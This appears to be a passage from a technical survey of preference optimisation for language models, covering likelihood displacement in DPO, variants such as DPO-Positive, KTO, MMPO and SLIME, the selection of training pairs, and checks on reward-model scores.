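Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They produced both kinds by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt was a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with. They first trained each model to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

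| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The largest fall, in the last row, is also the most harmless, since the probability went to the same word without its capital letter.

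Razin and colleagues explain the harmful cases by looking at how the model chooses a token. The model summarises the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each token by comparing this with the token's own fixed-length vector. If DPO changes only the hidden embedding, the embedding moves in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. Every token whose vector points in that direction then gets a higher score, regardless of the token's meaning.

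Suppose the first coordinate of a token's vector runs from disagreement to agreement and the second measures emphasis. "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−2, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). Then "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1), a direction of more agreement and less emphasis. One step of that size changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −3 and +1. If their probabilities were 85%, 5% and 10%, they become 53%, 0.4% and 46%. The step strengthens the preference for "No" over "Never", but it also makes "No" less likely and "Yes" much more likely.

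A theorem by Yuan and colleagues seems to contradict this, because it guarantees that the probability of a preferred single token rises. Their proof holds the hidden embeddings fixed, whereas Razin and colleagues let them change, as happens in practice.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings along each response, giving H⁺ and H⁻, and define the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity):

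H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

This is the condition for the preferred response to rise, with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. To test it, they ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by score and trained three models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred responses rose after training on low-scoring pairs and fell further as the score increased, without exception. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other had been suggested earlier as a predictor of displacement, but it did not identify the harmful pairs.

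The most serious result came from safety training, where DPO made models refuse unsafe prompts less often, although the training was meant only to make them refuse. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to unsafe prompts, and marked refusals as preferred over compliant answers. For over 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Adding supervised training on the preferred answers prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further.

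*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports large falls in the likelihood of preferred responses on test data as well as training data. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO step on one pair raised the likelihood of the preferred response and of responses with a similar meaning. The same spillover could lower the likelihood of a preferred response that resembles a dispreferred one elsewhere in the data. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall to a few outlier tokens. For example, a response's log-probability could drop by 10 because two tokens each became 148 times less likely, with the rest unchanged. When used with DPO, a regulariser aimed at such tokens kept the preferred responses close to their original likelihood.

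### A penalty below the reference probability

Yuan and colleagues' formulas also show what happens when the loss weights the preferred response k times as heavily as the dispreferred one. The table uses the same two gradients as before.

| Weight k | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| √5 ≈ 2.24 | +0.24 | −0.53 | +0.76 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

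Unless the gradients are parallel, a weight of ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖, here √5, raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. Yuan and colleagues propose this weight as the basis of a new method. The gap between the two responses grows more slowly than with equal weights, and at k = 3 the model stops learning the preference.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, raises the weight only when necessary. In Yuan and colleagues' notation the loss is

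−log σ(Δ − λ · max(0, log π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁺)))

where Δ is DPO's gap in implicit rewards. The subtracted term works like a margin that grows as the preferred response drops below its reference probability. In the opening example, Δ is 1.5 and the preferred response has dropped by 10. With λ = 0.5 the term is 5, so the loss is 3.53, compared with 0.69 at the start. The change that DPO rewards is now heavily penalised.

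When the preferred response is below its reference probability, its weight is 1 + λ/β times that of the dispreferred response, or 6 times here. In the two-gradient example, this would make both responses more likely and shrink the gap by 3. But the extra weight disappears once the preferred response returns to its reference probability, and the gap can grow again.

A simpler alternative adds a constant amount of supervised training on the preferred response. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared both approaches on Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback. Its method, MixDPO, outperformed both by keeping difficult pairs in training and introducing them through a curriculum. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes how DPO measures distance from the reference model.

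### Separate weights for desirable and undesirable responses

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do without pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. The name refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. If u = log(π/π₀) for a response, the losses are

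desirable: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(u − z₀))]

undesirable: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − u))]

The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model, and training treats it as a constant. Each loss applies a sigmoid to a single response, and because the sigmoid levels off, it limits the influence of wrong labels.

Using separate loss terms for desirable and undesirable responses doesn't by itself prevent displacement. In the opening example, with β = 0.1, z₀ = 0 and both weights at 1, the total KTO loss falls from 1 to 0.81 even though the desirable response has become less likely. The loss would rise only if λ_D were more than 1.84 times λ_U. Recovery is also harder because the loss levels off, so that at u = −50 the upward push on a desirable response is about 38 times weaker than at the start. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate makes the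 implicit rewards of both kinds of response decline.

The two weights, λ_D for desirable examples and λ_U for undesirable ones, replace prospect theory's coefficient for loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues also adjust them when the data are unbalanced, keeping λ_D times the number of desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the product of λ_U and the number of undesirable examples. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be 10 to 15. Even after they discarded 90% of the desirable examples, a Llama-7B model trained this way beat DPO. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving undesirable examples more total weight.

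Equal weights worked best on balanced data. The table shows accuracy for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, with λ_U = 1 throughout. GSM8K contains math word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, λ_D = 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
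| KTO, λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

KTO's lead over DPO in this experiment therefore doesn't come from favouring desirable responses. It doesn't come from training on more data either, because it persisted when KTO was trained on only one response from each pair (50.0% on GSM8K).

### The marginal-likelihood method

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, start from a loss that raises both responses, but the better one more. Each response gets a score s, which is its log-probability plus a fixed term calculated from the reference model. The method, MMPO, maximises

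log(e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻))

The gradient gives the preferred response a weight of σ(s⁺ − s⁻) and the dispreferred one a weight of σ(s⁻ − s⁺). Both weights are positive, and the preferred response gets the larger one only if it already scores higher. For the pair in the previous section with log-probabilities of −60 and −36, nearly all the weight would go to the dispreferred response, because it is shorter.

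Najafi and Fyshe also add the logistic loss on s⁺ − s⁻. In their published code the two terms cancel almost completely:

−log(e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻)) − log σ(s⁺ − s⁻) = −s⁺

With s⁺ = 1 and s⁻ = 0, for example, the terms are −1.31 and 0.31. This leaves ordinary supervised training on the preferred response, and the dispreferred one has no effect. The setting β appears only in the fixed term, so it cannot affect the gradient. This would explain why MMPO's results hardly changed with β, which the paper presents as one of its main advantages.

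The results are therefore best read as a comparison between supervised training and DPO. The table gives each method's best length-adjusted win rate against the model before preference training, and its average accuracy at that point on ten tests of general language ability.

| Model size | Win rate, MMPO | Win rate, DPO | Accuracy, MMPO | Accuracy, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 68.1 | 16.3 | 34.1 | 32.8 |
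| 360 million | 67.5 | 71.8 | 36.5 | 35.0 |
| 1 billion | 67.3 | 51.5 | 43.9 | 43.7 |
| 8 billion | 63.4 | 64.5 | 54.8 | 57.4 |

MMPO is far ahead of DPO on two of the smaller models, where DPO may have been unstable, but DPO leads on both measures at eight billion parameters. Size may not be the only reason, because the largest model was trained with memory-saving methods that update only a small part of it. Najafi and Fyshe also report that removing the normalisation of the fixed term slightly changed both measures. If they ran the published code, the normalisation could not have affected training, so the change shows how much results vary by chance.

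### SLIME

*SLIME* gives each side of the pair its own term and adds a margin between them. It uses no reference model. The three terms are:

anchor: −λ_w log π(y⁺)

floor: λ_l × the average over tokens t of y⁻ of softplus(−log π(t) − δ)^p

margin: λ_d · max(0, m_h − Δ) · σ(−κ(Δ − m_s))

The softplus function, log(1 + e^z), is a smooth version of max(0, z), so the floor term grows quickly when a dispreferred token becomes very improbable. The term is meant to protect grammar and partial reasoning, which are often correct in a dispreferred response.

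The margin term multiplies a hinge with a hard margin m_h by a sigmoid centred on a soft margin m_s. With the published settings of m_h = 1.5, m_s = 1, κ = 2.5 and λ_d = 1, it takes these values:

| Gap Δ | Hinge factor | Sigmoid factor | Margin term | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.924 | 1.386 | −1.19 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.349 | 0.087 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.076 | 0 | 0 |

A plain hinge with the same hard margin would still have a slope of −1 at a gap of 1.25. The sigmoid makes the loss flatten earlier, but its slope still jumps from −0.22 to zero at a gap of 1.5. Beyond that point, only the anchor and the floor are active, and both raise probabilities.

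The paper defines the gap as the difference between summed log-probabilities in the main text, but as the difference between per-token averages in the appendix. For the pair with log-probabilities of −60 and −36, summing gives a gap of −24 and a margin term of 25.5, while averaging gives a gap of 0.3 and a margin term of 1.02.

With averages, the other published settings (λ_l = 0.1, δ = 1.25 and p = 2.5) determine where suppression stops. At a gap of zero, when a dispreferred token's probability is below about 1.6%, the floor pushes that probability up harder than the margin term pushes it down.

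The experiments trained three models of three to four billion parameters on UltraFeedback data with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. GPT-style judges score models out of 10 on MT-Bench and by win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts.

| Model | Test | Supervised only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
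| Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3 4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME has the best MT-Bench score for every model. On Arena-Hard, DPO is ahead for Llama, and the uncertainty ranges of DPO and SLIME overlap for all three models. The paper reports no tuning of DPO or SimPO. Every method used the same learning rate, and each used one set of settings for all models. The paper attributes SimPO's collapse to 0.7 on Gemma to the loss of good responses, but poor settings may be as much of a cause. The experiments used a single random seed.

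The ablations on Gemma identify the anchor as the most important part.

| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| No anchor | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| No floor | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| No soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| No hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4 |

Without the anchor, SLIME performs about as well as DPO. Since the anchor is supervised training on the preferred responses, the most informative comparison would have been DPO with the same anchor, but the paper doesn't include it. Whether the floor helps depends on its exponent p. At p = 2.0 and p = 3.0 the model scored 5.76 and 5.66 on MT-Bench, about the same as with no floor.

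### When a fall is harmless or intended

It may be right for a preferred response to become less likely, because "preferred" only means better than one alternative. Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 3, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. With β = 1, the optimal policy in DPO's derivation gives A a probability of 84%, B 11% and C 4%. If the dataset contains only the comparison of B with C, the probability of the preferred response, B, should therefore fall from 33% to 11%. DPO-Positive would penalize that fall, and KTO would label B desirable although it is mediocre. However, the comparison doesn't show that the probability B loses should go to A. A model that moved it to a fourth, worse answer could have the same gap between B and C.

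*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) hypothesizes that some displacement is part of learning complex tasks. Under this hypothesis, preferred responses are often close to the reference model's most likely outputs. If following instructions well requires more varied answers, training has to move probability away from those outputs, which makes the preferred responses less likely. Razin and colleagues also consider displacement often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models there.

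Never lowering the probability of any response can also hurt performance. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared families of training methods on small artificial problems and on language models. Methods that lower the probability of some responses, or that train on the model's own fresh responses, generally did better than supervised training on fixed data. The advantage was greatest when the best responses were improbable under the reference model. When the reference model already favoured good responses, supervised training could be enough.

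The origin of the preferred responses therefore helps determine whether their probability should rise. Yuan and colleagues argue that it should rise or at least hold steady if a stronger model or a skilled person wrote them, but consider the right direction unclear if both responses came from a model still in training. Displacement is less likely to be harmless on tasks with few correct answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that several studies found DPO tends to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning, where probability taken from a correct answer can easily go to a wrong one.

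The most direct evidence comes from sampling the trained model's answers and judging them, as Razin and colleagues did with refusals. For open-ended requests, the judge must be something other than the model's own implicit reward, because the gap in implicit rewards grows whether the lost probability goes to better or worse answers.

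## Choosing training pairs and checking the learned reward

A developer who wants a model to learn from clear preferences can pair responses that differ more in quality, as measured by ratings or an existing reward model, or can change the margin in the loss. Many papers call both the quality difference and the loss term the margin, but they are set separately. Plain DPO ignores ratings, so it treats a pair whose ratings differ by five points the same as a pair whose ratings differ by one. A constant margin of 3 sets the same target gap in learned reward for two near-identical answers as for a good answer and a very poor one.

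### Quality differences and the quality of the preferred response

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the quality difference between paired responses while training with plain DPO. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated each response from 0 to 9, and each training run used 30,000 pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter model. Pairs whose ratings differed by 2 or 3 worked best. Averaged across benchmarks, models trained on them scored 1.29 points higher than models trained on pairs with a difference of 1, and 5.42 points higher than those trained on pairs with a difference of 4 or more. The researchers suggest that small differences are noisy and that large ones lead to overfitting. The evidence against large differences is stronger. On Arena-Hard, models trained on the moderate pairs beat those trained on large-difference pairs by 11.8 points, but beat those trained on small-difference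 pairs by only 0.2.

The rating of the preferred response mattered more than the difference in quality between the two responses. With the mix of quality differences held constant, training on pairs whose preferred response was rated at least 8 gave scores 9.35 points higher on average than training on pairs where it was rated at most 6. When the team added its selection rules one at a time to a set of 14,000 pairs, selecting for moderate differences raised the average score by 0.45 points, and selecting for higher ratings raised it by another 1.36. For the comparison of quality differences, the team describes balancing the number of pairs but not the ratings of the preferred responses, so those ratings may explain part of that result too.

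In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the two factors. They scored responses to UltraFeedback prompts with a Skywork reward model and built six datasets for plain DPO. In two cases they kept the preferred responses and replaced only the dispreferred ones. The table sorts the datasets by the average score of the preferred response. The last column gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three training runs.

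| Average score of preferred response | Average quality difference | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Throughout the table, the win rate rises and falls with the quality of the preferred response. With the same preferred responses, a larger quality difference adds only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The dispreferred response still has some effect. In a separate UltraFeedback test by Pan and colleagues, replacing good dispreferred responses with the worst ones raised the win rate from 33.6% to 36.5% when the preferred response was always the best one. Improving the preferred response while keeping the worst dispreferred one raised it more, from 25.8% to 36.5%.

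They explain this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If the dataset's preferred and dispreferred responses come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the policy is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · [π_w(y | x)/π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

If β = 1 and the dispreferred responses come from the reference model, π₀ and π_l cancel and the policy reproduces the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the preferred responses limit how good the policy can become. At the usual β = 0.1, however, a response that is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the dispreferred ones becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times more likely than under the reference model. The policy can then concentrate on the best of the preferred responses instead of copying their average quality.

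The team also tested training in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the current policy generates new dispreferred ones. They show that this is close to supervised training on the preferred responses when β is small. The two methods had win rates of 37.6% and 35.8% on UltraFeedback, and 19.0% and 18.7% on a smaller dataset.

Selecting for quality can introduce a shortcut if the better responses all come from one source. He et al. paired responses from the model they were training with responses from other models. When either source could supply the preferred response, the average score on three benchmarks was 29.4. It fell to 23.4 when the trained model always supplied the preferred response, and to 15.9 when it always supplied the dispreferred one. They suggest that the model learned to recognise the source instead of the quality.

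Another way to select pairs uses the reference model's own probabilities. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) calculates the gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token before training. If the gap is large and positive, the model already gives the preferred response a higher probability, so training on the pair adds little. If it is large and negative, training has to reverse a strong tendency, which can damage other abilities. On Anthropic's data, training on the fifth of the pairs with the least extreme gaps lowered a Llama model's average on general benchmarks by 0.08 points, while training on the most extreme fifth lowered it by 3.48. The full selection method also considers response length and vocabulary. Training on the 5% of harmlessness pairs it selected lowered the benchmark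 average by 0.93 points, compared with 5.42 for the full dataset. A random 5% lowered it by only 1.08 points, so most of the protection came from training on less data. Selection made a larger difference to accuracy on held-out preferences, which rose by 10.8 points with the selected pairs and 7.0 with the random ones.

### Best-of-N pairs

A common way to get good preferred responses is to generate N candidates for each prompt and keep the best. The dispreferred response is either the worst candidate or a random one of the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what reward function a model learns from such pairs.

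Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. The best of N candidates is no better than y only if all N are, which has probability F(y)^N. If each individual response is rare, y is therefore about N · F(y)^(N−1) times as common among the winners as among ordinary responses. When the dispreferred response is an independent ordinary one, the best score under the Bradley–Terry loss is the logarithm of this ratio, and the gap between two responses is

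Δ = (N − 1) log[F(y)/F(y′)]

The table applies this to a response at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the 50th.

| Candidates N | Target gap | Chance that the preferred response is below the median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 6.25% |
| 16 | 8.82 | 0.0015% |

The gap grows linearly with N even though the quality of the two responses never changes. It reflects how the developer constructed the pairs, so a gap of 8.82 is not evidence that nearly everyone shares the preference. The formula applies only approximately to the pairs developers normally use, in which both responses come from the same N candidates. The better response then wins every time, so the best gap has no upper limit unless the scores are bounded. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with bounded scores the solution approaches the formula's target as N grows.

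Larger target gaps make the order easier to learn, because only a larger estimation error can reverse it. But the comparisons also become less varied. With 16 candidates, the preferred response almost never comes from the lower half, so pairs of two poor responses are rare. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that using more candidates is better when labelled pairs are scarce, and using fewer is better when they are plentiful.

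Consistent with this, a larger N gave higher accuracy in their simulations when there were few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to ten points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, where an existing reward model supplied the labels, small values of N matched the accuracy of larger values as the number of pairs grew but never exceeded it. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but the N = 2 pairs required half as many generated responses.

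The advice for scarce labels depends on how annotators find the best response. A knockout tournament among N responses takes N − 1 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues state that it needs at most log₂ N, but that is the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs with N = 16 therefore need 30,720 human judgements, while the 8,192 pairs with N = 2 need only 8,192. A large N saves annotators' time only if they can pick the best response much faster than by comparing pairs, which may be possible with images but is unlikely with long answers.

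Pukdee and colleagues recommend generating more responses whose quality lies between those that the reward function must tell apart. In their safety test, adding lower-scoring responses raised accuracy and adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. The reward gap between two responses also depends on where they rank. With random dispreferred responses, the gap between the 10th and 20th percentiles is larger than the gap between the 50th and 90th (log 2 = 0.69 for each extra candidate, compared with 0.59), although the lower range contains only a quarter as many responses. If the worst candidate is used as the dispreferred response, the gaps are 0.81 and 2.20, which gives more weight to distinctions among good responses.

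In the best-of-N analysis, Pukdee and colleagues judged a reward function by how many pairs it ordered correctly, and by that measure a comparison between two mediocre responses can be just as useful. In the DPO experiments, Pan, He and their colleagues judged a language model by what it wrote. DPO shifts probability towards responses like the preferred ones, so the quality of those responses directly affects what the model writes. Raising N both improves the preferred response and widens the difference in quality between the two responses. The results of Pan and colleagues suggest that, for DPO, most of the benefit comes from the better preferred response.

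The DPO studies still disagree about large quality differences, which hurt in one and helped slightly in the other, perhaps because the studies measured quality on different scales. Nobody can convert four points on a 0–9 rating scale into Skywork scores, and the largest average difference in Pan and colleagues' data may have been moderate by He and colleagues' standard. Neither team varied the margin m in the loss, so a moderate m may not be a good choice for training even if a moderate quality difference is a good choice for data. Selecting pairs also limits how much a variable margin can help, as Meta's filtering by grade did for Llama 3.

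### When every response already has a score

Ratings can be used to train the reward function without pairs, by having it predict each rating. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare this pointwise method with a pairwise one that predicts the difference between two ratings for the same prompt, using squared error for both. They assume that a rating is the sum of the response's quality, an offset that depends only on the prompt, and random noise. The offset might arise because raters are stricter on technical questions. It cancels when the pairwise method subtracts one rating from the other.

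For example, suppose that a reward function can use only the number of sources that an answer cites.

| Prompt | Sources in the first answer | Rating | Sources in the second answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual question | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Technical question | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Within each prompt, one more source adds one point to the rating. But the straight line that best fits all four ratings is 8.8 − 2.2 × sources, so the pointwise method scores the worse answer higher for both questions. The pairwise method fits the two within-prompt differences, each of one point for one extra source, and learns the correct slope of 1.

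Now suppose that raters are equally strict on both prompts, so that the true rating is a constant plus the number of sources, and each observed rating adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The pointwise method can compare answers across prompts, from zero sources to three, so its estimate of the slope has a standard deviation of 0.45. The pairwise method has only two differences, each with the noise of two ratings, so its estimate has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is normally distributed, the pairwise slope has the wrong sign 16% of the time and the pointwise slope about 1% of the time. In this example, the pointwise method has the lower expected squared error if the prompts' offsets differ by less than about 2.2 points.

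Lee and colleagues prove that the same trade-off holds in general. When the developer chooses from a finite set of candidate reward functions, only the pointwise method's error bound contains a term for the offset. For linear reward functions, neither method's bound is always smaller, because the pairwise method can have a larger variance when answers to the same prompt rarely differ in the features that matter. In their simulation without an offset, the pointwise method did better in every run, as long as there was some chance of sampling both kinds of action for a prompt. When informative comparisons were rare, a large enough offset reversed this result.

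They then trained linear reward functions on a frozen language model's representations of responses to 800 prompts, with ratings from three existing reward models. They measured regret, the reward lost by choosing the response that the learned function ranks first instead of the best one. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, the pairwise method had significantly lower regret for all three sets of ratings. With 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Ordinary preference datasets have far fewer responses per prompt, so these gains may not carry over. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, which had two responses per prompt, predicting ratings worked about as well as the best pairwise loss.

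A developer with ratings can check how much the average rating varies between prompts. If raters apply different standards to different prompts, pairing responses to the same prompt removes the problem. If the ratings are comparable across prompts, turning them into pairs discards information, and a Bradley–Terry loss without a margin also discards the size of each rating difference.

### Clear preferences and faster learning

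Some theoretical work uses "margin" for a property of the annotators' preferences. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume that people usually have a clear favourite. For each alternative to the best response, the share of prompts on which the best response wins with a probability of at most ½ + t must be no more than

c · t^(α/(1−α))

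where c is a constant and α, between 0 and 1, measures how clear the preferences are. With α = 0.5 and c = 1, for example, the best response may win 60% of the time or less on at most 10% of prompts.

Luo and colleagues prove that, under the condition, the regret is at most a constant times E^(1/(3−2α)), where E is the average squared error of the learned scores. Without the condition, their bound is a constant times E^(1/3). Ignoring the constants, an error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 without the condition and about 0.03 with α = 0.5, and the bound approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1. Clear preferences help because when the best response is far ahead, a small error in the scores cannot change which response ranks first.

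The result applies to any method of estimating the scores, so using a loss with a larger m does not satisfy the condition. Neither does removing close pairs from the training data, if the policy will still be given prompts whose best answers are close. Clearer questions or more careful annotators can make the recorded preferences more decisive. These are upper bounds, and they don't predict the gain on a given dataset.

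### Representation distance

Even after careful selection, some pairs have much more influence on training than others. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, found a cause that a margin cannot correct. A reward model turns each response into a long vector h, its representation, and a final linear layer turns the vector into a score. For that layer, the length of the Bradley–Terry gradient is

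σ(−Δ) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

The first factor depends on how wrong the model is, and the second is the distance between its representations of the two responses. Xie and colleagues derive a similar upper bound for the rest of the network under a smoothness assumption.

Suppose two pairs both have a gap of −1, so that σ(−Δ) = 0.73, but their representations are 10 units apart in the first pair and 1 unit apart in the second. The final-layer gradients have lengths of 7.3 and 0.73. If the model trains on each pair separately with the same step size, the change in the final layer moves the first pair's gap 100 times as far, because the distance scales both the gradient and the effect of the weight change on the gap. A margin cannot compensate for this because it changes only the sigmoid factor, which is already 0.73 and cannot exceed 1.

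Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in RewardBench, where gradients grew with representation distance among pairs with nearly equal gaps. The reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients on average, since a correct solution and one with a single mistake can be nearly identical as text, while a refusal and a harmful answer are much further apart.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by

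μ/(‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and μ is a running average of the distances. The algorithm treats the weight as a constant when it calculates gradients. The running average keeps the typical weight near one even if all the representations grow during training. With μ = 5.5, the two gradients in the example both have a length of about 4. The method needs almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated both representations.

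Xie and colleagues tested NormBT on reward models with two and three billion parameters and on two datasets of 80,000 pairs. It improved performance across them, with gains of more than 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench. As with hard negatives, the risk is that similar representations may also mean that the two responses are equally good and the label is unreliable.

### Checking the scores

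The checks below need held-out comparisons and a second reward model trained on the same data without a margin. Accuracy by grade comes first because it is the easiest to run. If the margin is too large, accuracy on the closest pairs falls while accuracy on the clearest pairs stays the same or rises, as it did with the larger margins for Llama 2. If the margin is too small to matter, the two models have about the same accuracy for every grade. Confirming a difference of a point or two takes many pairs, because even with 300 pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.3 points. Counting only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong makes the comparison more sensitive.

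The next step is to plot the distribution of gaps for each grade. Average gaps should increase with the grade on both training and new pairs. If the margins are 1, 2 and 3 but the average gaps on new pairs are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the model has either met the margins by memorising the training pairs or not met them at all, and the training gaps show which. With a hinge loss, if the margin is too small, nearly every training pair exceeds it early on and the model stops learning from those pairs. Margins that are too large can split the scores into two clusters, as happened with Llama 2.

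Equally good responses provide another test of the gaps between scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. If "red" scores 3, "green" scores 1 and "brown" scores 0.5, the order is right, but the gap between red and green is 2, while the gap between green and brown is only 0.5. A policy trained on these scores would learn to say "red" more than it would learn to avoid wrong answers. Margins can cause this problem if the training data contain forced choices between equally good answers, because the loss then pushes apart scores that should be equal.

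The size of the errors shows whether the model is confidently wrong. Raw error sizes depend on the units of the scores, as the comparison of learned thresholds showed, so the developer should first divide each error by the typical gap under the same model. A margin that is too large tends to produce errors about as large as the correct gaps, because the loss keeps a steep slope on mislabelled pairs until the model has fitted them too. The largest errors are worth reading. A second annotator can identify wrong labels, and the remaining errors may share a feature, such as a longer dispreferred answer.

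Checking calibration requires several people to judge the same pairs. The developer groups the pairs by σ(Δ), the predicted chance of winning, and compares each group's average prediction with the share of people who chose that response. Ten judgements on one pair are too few, because the sampling error is 14 points when the true share is 70%. A group of 50 such pairs reduces the error to about two points. A margin inside the logistic loss makes the predictions too extreme, especially for narrow majorities. With a margin of 3 and equal grades from everyone, the score gap that minimizes the loss is nearly eight times as large as it should be when 55% of people agree, and twice as large when 95% do. Because this factor varies, dividing all the scores by one number cannot restore the right probabilities, although it can correct scores that are all too large by the same factor.

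The developer should also track the scale of the scores by scoring the same few hundred responses with each saved version of the model and recording their spread. If the spread doubles, a constant margin becomes half as large relative to a typical gap, while a margin taken from the batch average grows with the scores. The scale is more likely to drift in longer training, but developers may still want to train longer. Malik and colleagues found that more than one pass over the data can improve a reward model, contrary to the usual advice.

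A change of scale also affects the policy, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the penalty for leaving the reference model. Two margins compared at the same β may therefore have different effective penalties. Rescaling both sets of scores to the same spread on the fixed responses removes most of this difference. The average score for each prompt can also drift, because pairwise losses don't constrain it, so it should be subtracted before comparing spreads.

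### Checking the trained policy

The last check is to train a policy on the reward and have people, or a judge not used in training, evaluate its answers. This check requires the most resources, and *RewardBench 2* gives some support for using benchmark accuracy as a substitute. Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three incorrect ones. They report that benchmark scores correlate strongly with performance when the reward model picks the best of several responses, and that they are a useful signal for reinforcement learning. But a policy could do much worse if the reward model came from a different family of language models than the policy, so the top-ranked reward model was not always the best choice.

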